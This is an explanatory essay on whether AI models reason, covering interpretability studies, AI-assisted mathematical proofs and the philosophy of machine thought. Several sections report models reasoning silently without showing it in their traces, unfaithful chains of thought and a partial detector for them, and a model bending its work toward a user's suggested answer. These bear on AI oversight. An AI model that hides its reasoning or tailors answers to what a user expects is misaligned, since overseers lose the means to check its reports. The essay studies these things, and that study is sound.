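Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model when Anthropic's researchers studied it, and it is now two years old. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) covers their work on newer Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, using a different method. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the pattern that, averaged over a thousand passages, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. They call these patterns the J-space. Comparing the model's activity with them gives a list of words the model is disposed to write, whether or not it writes them.

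The researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active on the way to the answer, 8. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. They also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while asking about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, a single change would have altered at most one answer. So the model can use at least some of its intermediate results for many purposes.

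The researchers also removed the most active J-space patterns throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its accuracy on problems with several steps dropped to almost zero. This damage was selective, which makes it more informative than a general loss of ability. The effect was also selective when they changed "Spanish" to "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. When asked, Claude named the language as French and chose Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

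The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. The J-space may also be only an approximation of the space in which the model does its thinking, and *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, distinguishes the two.

Other researchers have used the same technique to check traces. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, followed these internal words through the traces of two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, and trained a classifier to tell faithful traces from unfaithful ones. They measured success as

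balanced accuracy = (share of faithful traces recognised + share of unfaithful traces recognised) ÷ 2

The classifier averaged 0.75 on Qwen3's traces, compared with about 0.58 for a language model that judged only the text and 0.50 for guessing. Internal activity evidently contains information about faithfulness that a reader of the trace can't see, but the classifier is wrong about a quarter of the time, so it can't establish whether any single trace is faithful.

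### General rules or special cases?

Ben's method works for any prices because *x* can stand for any number. Psychologists call units like *x* symbols, and many have argued that human thought depends on them. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), some of the strongest evidence for this view has been people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. A network contains only lists of numbers, so critics have often assumed that it must rely on a large collection of special cases.

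The addition example seems to support the critics, since the model relies on memorised pairs of digits. But McCoy, Soulos and colleagues found something close to symbols inside seven open language models (*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026).

They started from the problem of word order. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding together its patterns for the three words, "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. A theory from 1990 avoids this by multiplying each word's pattern by a pattern for its position before adding:

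code for the sentence = (cats × subject) + (chase × verb) + (dogs × object)

Here is a toy version without the verb. Let "cats" be 3 and "dogs" be 1, and let the subject position be (1, 0) and the object position (0, 1):

cats chase dogs = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

dogs chase cats = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

The two sentences now have different codes, and a network can recover which word was in which position. Real codes have thousands of numbers, and the network may stretch and rotate them, so nobody could see the structure just by looking at the numbers.

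McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the internal activity of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it read problems in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They then replaced the model's internal representations of the problem in every layer with those produced by the formula, and let the model answer. Its average accuracy on each of six tasks stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

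The researchers also used the formula to edit one part of a problem without changing the rest. In −2 + 3 × −4, they replaced the code for 3 with the code for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. In a sentence about economists stopping some polite tourists, they made "polite" describe the economists instead. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as if it had read the edited problem 90.3% of the time on average.

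A sceptic could reply that the model might store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated entries in a huge table. To test this, the researchers left some combinations out when they fitted the formula. If the entries were unrelated, the formula could only guess how the missing words fitted into the missing positions:

chance of guessing right with *n* missing combinations = 1 ÷ (1 × 2 × … × *n*)

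With three missing, that is 1 in 6. The formula did much better than guessing on every task except arithmetic. The arithmetic result could be noise, but it would also make sense if the model handles numbers partly through memorised combinations, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models are approximately but not exactly symbolic. In a true symbol system, an edit would work every time. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from gpt-oss-20b's code for the full stop at the end. Because the model's codes are a noisy version of the underlying structure, the network got 71% of sentences exactly right from them, compared with 96% from the formula's cleaner version.

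These findings concern how the model represents a problem. McCoy and colleagues leave open how it builds the codes and what later layers do with them. Ben and Cleo could copy down the same total and difference in the same notation, and then one could solve an equation while the other guessed. Similar representations are therefore only weak evidence of similar processes. They do rule out some processes, since a system that didn't represent positions couldn't tell 7 − 4 from 4 − 7, but they leave many others possible, including ones that fail where a person would succeed. In earlier research, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop orderly codes only for the combinations in its training data.

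The Texas and France swaps are better evidence about how a model reaches its answer, because they show a later step using the result of an earlier one. Together with the addition case, they suggest that models have both general steps and special-case rules, and often use both on the same question. Studdiford and Lupyan found components in Gemma that respond to a problem's content and to its abstract relations, which also fits this description.

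### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model can get from Dallas to Austin without writing "Texas". To see how much more models can do silently, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 of them on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. In one condition, the models had to answer immediately. In the other, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared before the answer. These numbers were the same for every problem, so they gave no information about any particular one.

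| Model | Sums, answering at once | Sums, after 1–100 | Multiplication, answering at once | Multiplication, after 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Pfau and colleagues had needed special training to make a small network benefit from rows of dots. Some of these newer models benefited from irrelevant tokens without such training, probably because the extra tokens let them do more computation. But this can't explain every case, because on one version of the multiplication test, an open model still improved when the researchers blocked the irrelevant tokens from receiving any information from the question.

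Baherwani and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they couldn't control how each company runs its models, and because the two GPT models required a slightly different procedure. This warning applies to the jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, which looks like rapid growth in silent calculation.

They also told Claude Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. With the irrelevant numbers, it did so for 44.5% of odd products, compared with 33.5% without them, and it multiplied as well as before on the other problems. Nothing in the text showed that it was checking. The check is easy, since a product is odd only when both numbers are, and the irrelevant numbers did not significantly help with harder rules.

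Baherwani and colleagues expect silent reasoning to become more robust as models grow, because larger models do more internal computation. Developers also have a reason to encourage it, since short answers are cheaper to produce. But when the researchers tried to strengthen the ability in one open model, neither imitation nor reinforcement learning produced a lasting benefit from irrelevant tokens.

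*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should treat a model's internal states as the main place where its reasoning happens. Wang compares three explanations of why written reasoning traces help: the model reasons through the words themselves, the traces help only by giving it extra computation, or it reasons in internal states that the words only partly reflect. The first doesn't easily explain why unfaithful traces can still be useful. The second can't explain why changing one particular internal pattern changes the answer in a particular way. Wang therefore prefers the third, but only as a working assumption. He would give it up if experiments that held the amount of computation fixed repeatedly showed that changing the words had more effect than changing the internal states.

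The first and third explanations are more compatible than this suggests, because on a long problem such as the cup swaps, the internal states depend on written tokens to carry results forward. Wang accepts that the words matter more on tasks that force a model to write out its steps.

Because a model can reason without writing every step down, its trace can leave out steps that affected the answer, even when the steps it contains are real. This doesn't in itself make models less like people, since a person may also solve an easy equation in their head.

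### A workspace like the brain's?

Anthropic's researchers borrowed the idea of a workspace from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared channel that the other systems can read.

The J-space resembles this channel in several ways. Claude can report what is in it and can hold something there on request. When the researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active. The J-space also holds only a few dozen concepts at once, which make up under 10% of the model's internal activity. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see "several points of close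 similarity" with the human workspace. Anthropic invited their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

The two workspaces do similar things with different machinery. In the brain, signals circulate between regions, while in a language model they pass through the layers once for each token. Signals can return to the first layer only through the text, so a model's trace partly does the job of the brain's loops. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clear equivalent of the brain's separate input systems, and they don't know whether concepts compete to enter the J-space as abruptly as they seem to in the human workspace.

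The resemblance may also come from the task. A shared channel lets a system work out a result once and use it in many ways, which would help any system that has to solve varied problems in several steps. If so, training could produce a workspace in a model without making its individual steps humanlike. Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59 shows how different those steps can be. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the brain may combine words and positions the way their formula does, but they tested only artificial networks.

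Claude's reasoning appears to be more closely tied to words than people's is. Evelina Fedorenko's scans show that the brain's language network hardly responds while people solve logic problems, whereas Claude's silent reasoning depends on patterns tied to words it might write. But Gurnee and colleagues found those patterns by searching for ones tied to words, so their method could have missed a part of the model that reasons without such patterns.

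## If the answer is right, does it matter how it was reached?

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gets 95 when it adds 36 and 59, but it uses a method that no school teaches. Someone who only needs the sum has no reason to care about the method. People often confuse two arguments based on this idea. The practical argument is that we should use whatever works, check its answers and leave the mechanism to specialists. The philosophical argument is that anything that performs as a reasoner does is a reasoner. Someone can accept the practical argument and reject the philosophical one, as most people do when they trust a pocket calculator without thinking that it reasons.

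How much the process matters depends on what someone wants from the answer:

| Purpose | Does the process matter? | Must it be human-like? |
|---|---|---|
| Using an answer that someone has checked | Hardly at all | No |
| Trusting an answer that nobody has checked | Only if it affects how dependable the answers are | No |
| Predicting how a model will do on new kinds of question | A great deal | No, though people find human-like processes easier to predict |
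| Explaining how the model works | It is the whole subject | No |
| Crediting the model with reasoning | Philosophers disagree | Usually not |

### Two famous problems

Mathematics supplies the best evidence for both arguments. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid does a little better:

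number of pairs = at least *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*), for some constant *C*

The fraction *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could prevent this, and most experts agreed. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. The model had found arrangements of more and more points in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount, and Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that this amount can be 0.014. The model was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics.

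The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from more complicated systems, called number fields. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage of the model's trace that ends "Number fields deserve a closer look."

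The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use it to estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

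The unit distance proof is clearer evidence of what a model can do alone than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge explains that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The unit distance model received the problem and produced the proof in one go. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether something like Lean had helped, he replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". His reply matters because Kambhampati and Mitchell attribute part of the success of leading systems to ordinary software that guides the model and checks its output.

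### Why a checked proof stands

To check that the ball costs five cents, the teacher works out that the bat costs $1.05 and that the two prices add up to $1.10. Ada's remembered answer and Ben's calculated one both pass, because the check doesn't depend on how they got the answer.

A formal proof works the same way. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines one as a proof that someone, usually with a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The reasoning behind a certificate is short:

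1. The kernel accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the axioms.
2. The kernel has accepted this proof.
3. So the theorem follows from the axioms.

If a proof passes checking, the theorem is equally good whether the proof came from inspired guesswork, pattern matching or careful deduction.

However, the first premise is a claim about a mechanism. Mathematicians trust the kernel because they know how it works, but in 2026 AI models helped people find several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that the usual protection is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also created a checker that comes with a mathematical proof of its reliability. Checking an answer therefore still requires people to understand a mechanism, but that mechanism is a small program they can study rather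 than a huge network that nobody understands well.

People also have to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. It states that for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and any *n* of at least 3,

*a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*

This is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement can't have a valid proof, but a true statement can also differ from the one a reader has in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 of those cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper is about a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

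Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the code for the Riemann proof compiled, that several checkers accepted it, and that it proved the statement experts had already vetted for Lean's main library. The check on the unit distance proof is slightly weaker. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in 14,831 lines of Lean that assumes two older theorems instead of proving them.

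### Knowing that and knowing why

A machine-checked proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran four separate machine checks of the Lean code, and all of them passed. He also drafted a human-readable guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages and still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses, so no one could yet read a complete explanation of why the theorem was true.

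Some mathematicians find this unsatisfying. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians gain knowledge by testing their own mental pictures until they withstand every objection, and a certificate can't do that for them. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, asked whether it had taught anyone something new. His answer was "a moderated yes", because the proof shows that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, though it introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

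"How the answer was reached" can mean the proof of a theorem or the model's search for that proof. Friedman and Bloom care about the proof. A mathematician who works through all of it understands why the theorem is true, even if the model found the key idea by accident. So wanting to understand mathematics is a reason to want a readable proof, but not a model that reasons like a person.

### Trusting an unchecked answer

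Outside mathematics and programming, answers seldom come with proof that they are correct. Defenders of the practical argument can point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Mitchell herself made the comparison in Quanta Magazine. AlphaFold relies on complicated statistical associations that nobody can spell out, but they seem to work. Bubeck similarly wants models to "solve problems that matter" and speed up scientific research.

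A track record can justify trust without any knowledge of the process. If a system has error rate *e*, the probability that *n* randomly chosen answers are all right is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls below 5% once *e* is greater than about 3 ÷ *n*. So if someone checks 300 randomly chosen answers and all are right, it is reasonable to believe that the error rate is below about 1%. This works equally well for a person, a table of stored answers or a network that no one understands.

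Judging a model by its answers works only if later questions come from the same mix as the checked ones. Quanta Magazine reports that Mitchell uses Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s, as a cautionary tale. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof and was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was reacting to tiny movements people made when the taps reached the right number. If the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually failed. Nobody could have predicted this from his right answers to people who knew the answer, however many he gave.

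Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, gave right answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell sees the same danger in reasoning models, because nobody can trust answers reached that way. Hans's reasons were wrong because he relied on a cue that depended on what the questioner believed rather than on the numbers, so he would have answered wrongly whenever the questioner was mistaken. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to find a cosine, a wrong suggestion would have led it to a wrong answer.

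By this test, a right reason doesn't have to be a human one. Haiku's method of adding 36 and 59 is strange, but both of its pathways depend on the numbers in the question, so the answer changes correctly when the numbers do. This fits Tal Linzen's requirement that a system apply an algorithm reliably. A calculator meets that requirement even though its circuits work nothing like a mind, and a tired student doing long division may fail it despite using a human process.

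OpenAI's October papers show what can go wrong when answers lack a certificate. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn because of a sign error. That is a small number out of hundreds, but a reader could not have known in advance which three had the error.

### Predicting what a model can do next

Even a large number of checked answers may not reveal how a model will do on a different sort of question. Imagine two models, P and Q, that take a test in which 5% of the questions are unusual. P follows a sound method and slips at random. Q uses a shortcut that always works on common questions and never on unusual ones. Their accuracy depends on the mix:

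accuracy = (share of common questions × accuracy on them) + (share of unusual questions × accuracy on them)

| Model | Common questions | Unusual questions | Test score, with 5% unusual | Score in use, with 60% unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Q | 100% | 0% | 95% | 40% |

The test can't separate the two models, but anyone who knew about Q's shortcut would expect its score to collapse.

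Mathematicians had to make a prediction of this kind after the unit distance result. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, at first misheard the news and believed that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether human mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn that the model had *disproved* it. He thought a proof would have required a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He added that he didn't know whether this had happened. The result was equally certain either way, but he cared about the process because it affected what he should expect next.

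Gowers also outlined a way to measure how hard a proof is to find:

difficulty = 2^*k* + *t*

*k* is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and *t* is the time the expert would then need. The term 2^*k* accounts for an expert who has to try every possible set of hints instead of being given the right one. The hint "look for a counterexample" might count as one bit, or slightly more because few people expected one to exist. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needed a fairly short set of hints, because many of its ideas had already been published.

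Bloom's explanation is similar. To find the construction, a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think number fields worth exploring, and know a specialised branch of number theory. Few people would have met all four conditions. Bloom concluded that AI often succeeds through great patience and wide technical knowledge. If he is right, models should do best on problems whose solutions combine existing tools in unlikely ways.

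Gowers doubted that any such limit would last, and six months later the Riemann hypothesis was proved. Williams notes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. A larger uncertainty, he says, is whether the ability to prove such theorems extends far beyond mathematics and programming. A model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

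We expect someone who can prove a deep theorem to be able to count the coffee mugs in a photograph, because we assume that other people's minds work roughly like our own. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that this expectation doesn't hold for reasoning models. A model's behaviour can be predictable even if its process isn't human-like, but then our experience of people is a poor guide and we need evidence about that particular process.

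A wrong explanation can also produce good results. Kambhampati compares taking the meaning of traces seriously to believing that the Sun goes round the Earth, since astronomers who believed this could still predict the positions of the planets fairly well. Pradeep Dasigi of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence worries that if researchers assume traces work because they express thoughts, they may overlook better ways to steer models towards right answers.

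### Turing's replacement

The philosophical argument goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

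Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the imitation game well. The lecture slides *The Turing Test* point out that this implies success in the game is at most sufficient for intelligence, not necessary. The slides also argue that Turing wanted to expose prejudice against machines and never meant to propose a test, whereas the philosopher Ned Block reads him as defining intelligence in terms of behaviour.

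If machine thinking can be very different from human thinking, as Turing conceded, then proof that a model reasons is not proof that it reasons like a person. Defenders of the philosophical argument sometimes treat the two claims as one.

The imitation game measures how closely a machine resembles a person more than how well it reasons. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people play it against several language models. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to adopt a human-like persona, and much less often when they didn't. The persona presumably did little to improve the model's reasoning. Similarly, a machine that instantly multiplied ten-digit numbers would lose the game at once because people can't do that, even though the ability wouldn't make its reasoning any worse.

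Today's version of the argument therefore relies on performance at reasoning rather than on imitation. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, counts a system as reasoning if it draws good inferences across many subjects, and sets aside whether it has the mental states that accompany inference in people. This is a reasonable way to use the word "reasoning", but it settles by definition the philosophical question of whether good performance is enough.

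In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that the choice of words matters because people who deny that AI can think often infer that it will never discover anything new. The 2026 proofs refute that inference. He also notes that nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts, although once only people and animals lifted things. But everyone agrees on what lifting is, while the dispute about AI is partly about what counts as reasoning.

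### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation while only one of them was intelligent. His example was a machine whose programmers have written down and stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but it would only be looking up replies, and any intelligence in them would have come from the programmers.

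This machine is like an Ada who has memorised the answer for every possible pair of prices. The teacher could not catch her by changing the numbers, which worked on the real Ada.

Nobody could build the machine. Even if a person had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, the machine would need 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ entries to cover a conversation with 30 turns, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block didn't think this mattered, because he was discussing what intelligence is. If intelligence were only a matter of behaving the right way, the machine would be intelligent however large it had to be. Anyone who finds that absurd has to admit that the process matters too.

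A real language model has only billions or trillions of parameters, so it can't store an answer to everything, as Block's imagined machine does. Rothschild argues that there isn't enough training text in the world for models to answer by copying, and that choosing the right passage to copy would itself take inference. Good performance across a huge range of new problems is therefore good evidence that a model does something more general than looking up answers. Block's example shows that there is more to reasoning than performance, but performance can still be evidence of reasoning.

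Many philosophers who accept that machines could think agree with Block. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Either neurons or chips can play that role, but something has to. Nothing in Block's machine does, because it has no inner state that works like a belief or an intermediate conclusion. Functionalism therefore differs from the results argument. In Marr's terms, for functionalists the middle level matters but the bottom level doesn't.

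### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued against functionalism about computers as well. He imagined himself locked in a room, where people pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to pass back, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

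Functionalists usually reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand. But his report shows that there is no understanding in his head only if he would be aware of any that was there, and he might not be. Gazzaniga's split-brain patient chose a shovel to match a snow scene, although the half of his brain that could speak had no information about the snow.

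The example also relies on a misleading picture of how much calculation is involved. A language model performs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token. At one calculation per second, a man running a 100-billion-parameter model by hand would need over 6,000 years to produce one token. It is hard to trust our intuitions about what such a system would or wouldn't understand.

Whether or not Searle is right, his argument is about understanding, and some reasoning seems possible without understanding. Anyone can infer from "all borogoves are mimsy" and "this is a borogove" that this is mimsy, without knowing what those words mean. His argument also applies to every program, so it can't distinguish a model that solves the equation from one that remembers the answer. No experiment on a model's internal activity could count for or against the argument.

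### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian's account of inference is more useful because it gives researchers something to look for. In *What is inference?* (2014), he argues that one thought can cause another without the person inferring the second from the first. For example, a gloomy man notices that he is having fun, and this makes him think about all the suffering in the world, but he doesn't infer the suffering from the fun. Boghossian proposes that people infer a conclusion only if they take their premises to support it and draw it for that reason.

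Ada meets half of this condition. She may well see that her algebra supports "five cents", but she didn't reach the answer because of it.

The word "therefore" in a trace is weak evidence that a model takes its premises to support its conclusion, since models also write it when they have already settled on an answer. The Dallas experiment is better evidence, because the capital the model named depended on the state it was representing. But dependence alone isn't enough, since the gloomy man's thought also depends on his earlier one. The model's conclusion should also depend on whether the premise *supports* it. Researchers could test this by keeping the premise but breaking its link to the conclusion, for example by stating that Texas has moved its capital to Houston. If the answer changed to Houston, they could look for the internal state responsible and alter it directly.

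Models sometimes clearly fail the condition. Arcuschin and colleagues caught some models using illogical steps. When these models saw such a step on its own, they could recognise that the support was missing, but they had drawn the conclusion anyway.

The condition is controversial even for people. Young children seem to make inferences before they have any idea of one claim supporting another. The condition also faces a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is just another belief, it seems to become an extra premise, and the thinker then needs a further belief about what the enlarged set of premises supports. Boghossian tries to avoid the regress by treating inference as following a rule, and he allows that rule-following may have no further analysis. That makes it hard to prove that a model isn't following rules in this sense.

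A functionalist can say that a thinker takes the premises to support a conclusion if it has a state that helps produce the conclusion and leads the thinker to give the conclusion up when it learns that the support is missing. That same state must be behind what the thinker says about support, since Block's machine could say the right things too. Someone who thinks that inference has to be conscious will reject this analysis, and no experiment on a model's reasoning will change their mind.

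If the functionalist is right, the condition applies to each inference separately, not to a solver as a whole. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer depended on a real calculation when the problem required the square root of 0.64, but not when it required the cosine of 23,423. So the model may have reasoned in the first case and only appeared to in the second.

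## What does the comparison of aircraft with birds show?

People who see nothing wrong with Claude 3.5 Haiku's unusual way of adding often point out that aircraft fly without flapping their wings. This comparison is almost as old as AI research. People have used it to defend that research, to dismiss the question of whether machines can think as a dispute over words, and to argue that AI researchers shouldn't try to imitate people.

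### From flapping wings to submarines

Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the comparison in a 1960 paper, *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, to answer people who thought machines could never be intelligent. He admitted that inventors had wasted a lot of effort on flapping wings, but said they succeeded once they began to understand lift. Natural laws keep a bird in the air, and Armer thought they also govern what happens in a person's head. He believed engineers could reproduce those processes once they understood them.

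In *Computers Then and Now*, the British computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes (1967) told an audience of computer scientists that engineers who took their inspiration from animals had usually been misled, and gave flapping wings as his example. He was talking about factory machines that assemble parts, not about reasoning, and he expected those machines to look more like machine tools than like fingers and thumbs.

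In a 1984 keynote speech, *The threats to computing science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called Turing's question of whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". He gave no argument, but presumably he meant that English speakers say that aircraft fly but not that submarines swim, and that we learn nothing about submarines from this difference.

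Dijkstra disliked all human terms for computers, although his remark is often taken as a defence of machine thinking. In *Computing Science*, he called the use of such terms a symptom of professional immaturity, so he would probably have disliked the name "reasoning model". His remark is a good reply to someone who only wants to know whether the word "reasoning" applies. But Haiku did not carry the 1 when it added 36 and 59, and that fact doesn't depend on what anyone calls the process.

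In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to making the imitation of people a goal of AI. A program would have to hide its inhuman talents to pass for a person, which they compared to gluing a beak and feathers onto an airplane. They thought that when nobody knew what kept a bird up, it made sense for inventors to copy as much of the bird as possible and find out which parts mattered. But progress came when inventors set themselves practical goals instead. The Wright brothers treated power, lift, stability and steering as separate problems, and used unbirdlike devices such as box kites and vertical fins.

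Hayes and Ford also imagined a Turing test for flight, in which a machine has to fly so much like a bird that an observer can't tell the two apart. They predicted that no aircraft will ever pass, and nobody thinks aviation has failed because of that.

Blay Whitby, a philosopher of AI, had developed the same comparison with Masoud Yazdani in a 1987 article about "building birds out of beer cans". In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997), Whitby argued that AI needs an account of intelligence that refers to neither humans nor machines, just as aerodynamics explains flight without depending on birds or aircraft.

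### Reasoning models as aircraft

Reasoning models have revived the comparison. After Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported that models' accuracy collapses on large puzzles, the technology writer Chris McKay accepted their results in *Do Airplanes Fly?* but suggested that critics might be expecting flapping wings when they should be looking for jet engines. He argued that what matters is whether a method reliably reaches sound conclusions.

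Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, made a more cautious version of the comparison in October 2025. According to Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, he wrote that researchers who build language models are "summoning ghosts" rather than building animals, and that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. *Speaking with ghosts* reports that he thought further training might make models more like animals, or that they might stay permanently different and still be extremely useful.

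Quanta Magazine's essay on AI reasoning instead compares the word "reasoning" with "horsepower". Its writer talks about his car's horsepower without believing there are horses under the hood, and he intends to use "reasoning" the same way until scientists have a clearer account of what models do. His view is closer to Dijkstra's than to McKay's, because he accepts the word without claiming that the machine does the same job as well.

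### The argument and the catapult

As an argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. There is a standard for flight that doesn't mention birds.
2. Aircraft meet that standard without flying the way birds do.
3. There is also a standard for reasoning that doesn't mention people.
4. So a model might meet the standard for reasoning without reasoning the way people do.

The comparison shows only that models might reason well without reasoning like people, but that is enough to refute the common argument that they can't. That argument assumes that only nature's method can succeed, and aircraft show that this isn't true in general. The comparison can't show that any particular model reasons, since most machines without flapping wings don't fly.

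Even the first premise needs care. George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, warned that a researcher who ignores birds and simply picks a measure of flight to maximize may end up with a catapult. Suppose the measure is distance. Ignoring air resistance, a stone launched at the best angle travels

distance = speed² ÷ acceleration due to gravity

Ignoring air resistance, a stone thrown at 40 metres per second can travel 40² ÷ 9.8, or about 163 metres. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in December 1903, covered about 37 metres. The stone travels farther, although it isn't flying.

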